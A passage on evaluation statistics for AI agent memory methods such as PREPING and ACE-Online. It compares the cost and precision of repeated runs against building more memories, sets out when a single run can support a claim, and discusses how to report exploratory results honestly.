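Repeated runs improve precision more on some tasks than on others. NIST compared two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, on which a set of models averaged about 83 percent. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, difficulty varied less between questions, and answers to the same question varied more. Repeated runs would therefore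 improve precision more on the logic questions, while adding new questions would help more on the table problems.

When a method builds a memory, the choice between running more tests and building more memories depends on construction noise. The table uses PREPING's costs, an assumed standard deviation of 2 points across repeated tests of one memory, and two possible levels of construction noise.

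| Design | Cost | Standard error, construction noise of 4 points | Standard error, construction noise of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memory, three full tests | $27 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Three memories, one full test each | $30 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Nine memories, each tested on a third of the tasks | $40 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Six memories, one full test each | $61 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Testing one memory three times costs only $3 less than building three, and it is the least precise design in both columns. In the design with nine memories, the team divides the scenarios at random into three parts and tests each part with three different memories. This works because building a PREPING memory costs less than a fifth as much as testing it on every task. If construction noise is high, this design is as precise as six full runs and costs a third less.

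Dividing the tasks has drawbacks. The calculation assumes that a memory's good or bad effects are spread across the three parts, so the team should divide the scenarios at random. Each scenario's three variants must stay together, or the team can't calculate SGC. ACE-Online should still run on all the tasks, because an online method that sees only a third of them has less to learn from, so each additional ACE-Online run costs the full $29.

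### When one run is enough

One run of each method can support a claim if the difference is large compared with the noise and someone has already measured that noise in similar experiments. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so it must exceed about 2.8σ to be significant. When σ is 2 points, this threshold is about 5.5 points, and the true difference must be about 8 points to have an 80 percent chance of exceeding it. PREPING's 17.1-point lead over the agent without memory would have been convincing after one run, but its 1.1-point deficit against ACE-Online would not.

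Borrowing a value of σ is riskier for memory methods. On AppWorld, the reported standard deviation of the overall average is 0.9 points for the agent without memory and 5.1 for Direct Memory. A team that assumed 0.9 for a new memory method could badly overestimate the strength of its evidence. Until someone has measured a method's construction noise, it is better to build at least a few memories.

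A single run is also enough to find bugs, estimate costs and decide what to try next. In a paper, the author should say that the score comes from a single run and avoid ranking methods whose scores are only a few points apart.

### Exploratory results and strict thresholds

Some researchers worry that statistical rules will suppress promising ideas. Suppose a new method is truly 3 points better than the old one, and σ is 2 points for both. With three runs of each, a t-test finds a significant difference only about 29 percent of the time. A team that dropped every idea with a p-value above 0.05 would discard about seven in ten improvements of this size.

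The threshold is a poor filter for early ideas because missing a good one can be worse than spending another $20 on a bad one. In the same example, a team could run each idea once and keep any that beat a single run of the old method. This would keep about 86 percent of the 3-point improvements, along with half of the ideas that make no difference. The team would then need about eight new runs of each remaining method to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a 3-point gain. The first runs shouldn't count towards the final score, because the team chose the ideas that did well in them.

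Conferences can accept unconfirmed results without lowering the standard for claims that one method is better than another. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines include a "Concept & Feasibility" category for highly novel ideas that are too broad for a single paper to validate. The category requires high originality and significance, so a routine gain of 2 points would not qualify.

Ordinary papers can also report exploratory results, if the wording matches the evidence. For example, an author could describe the 5-point gain from starting ACE-Online with PREPING's memory as promising but say that new runs are needed to confirm it.
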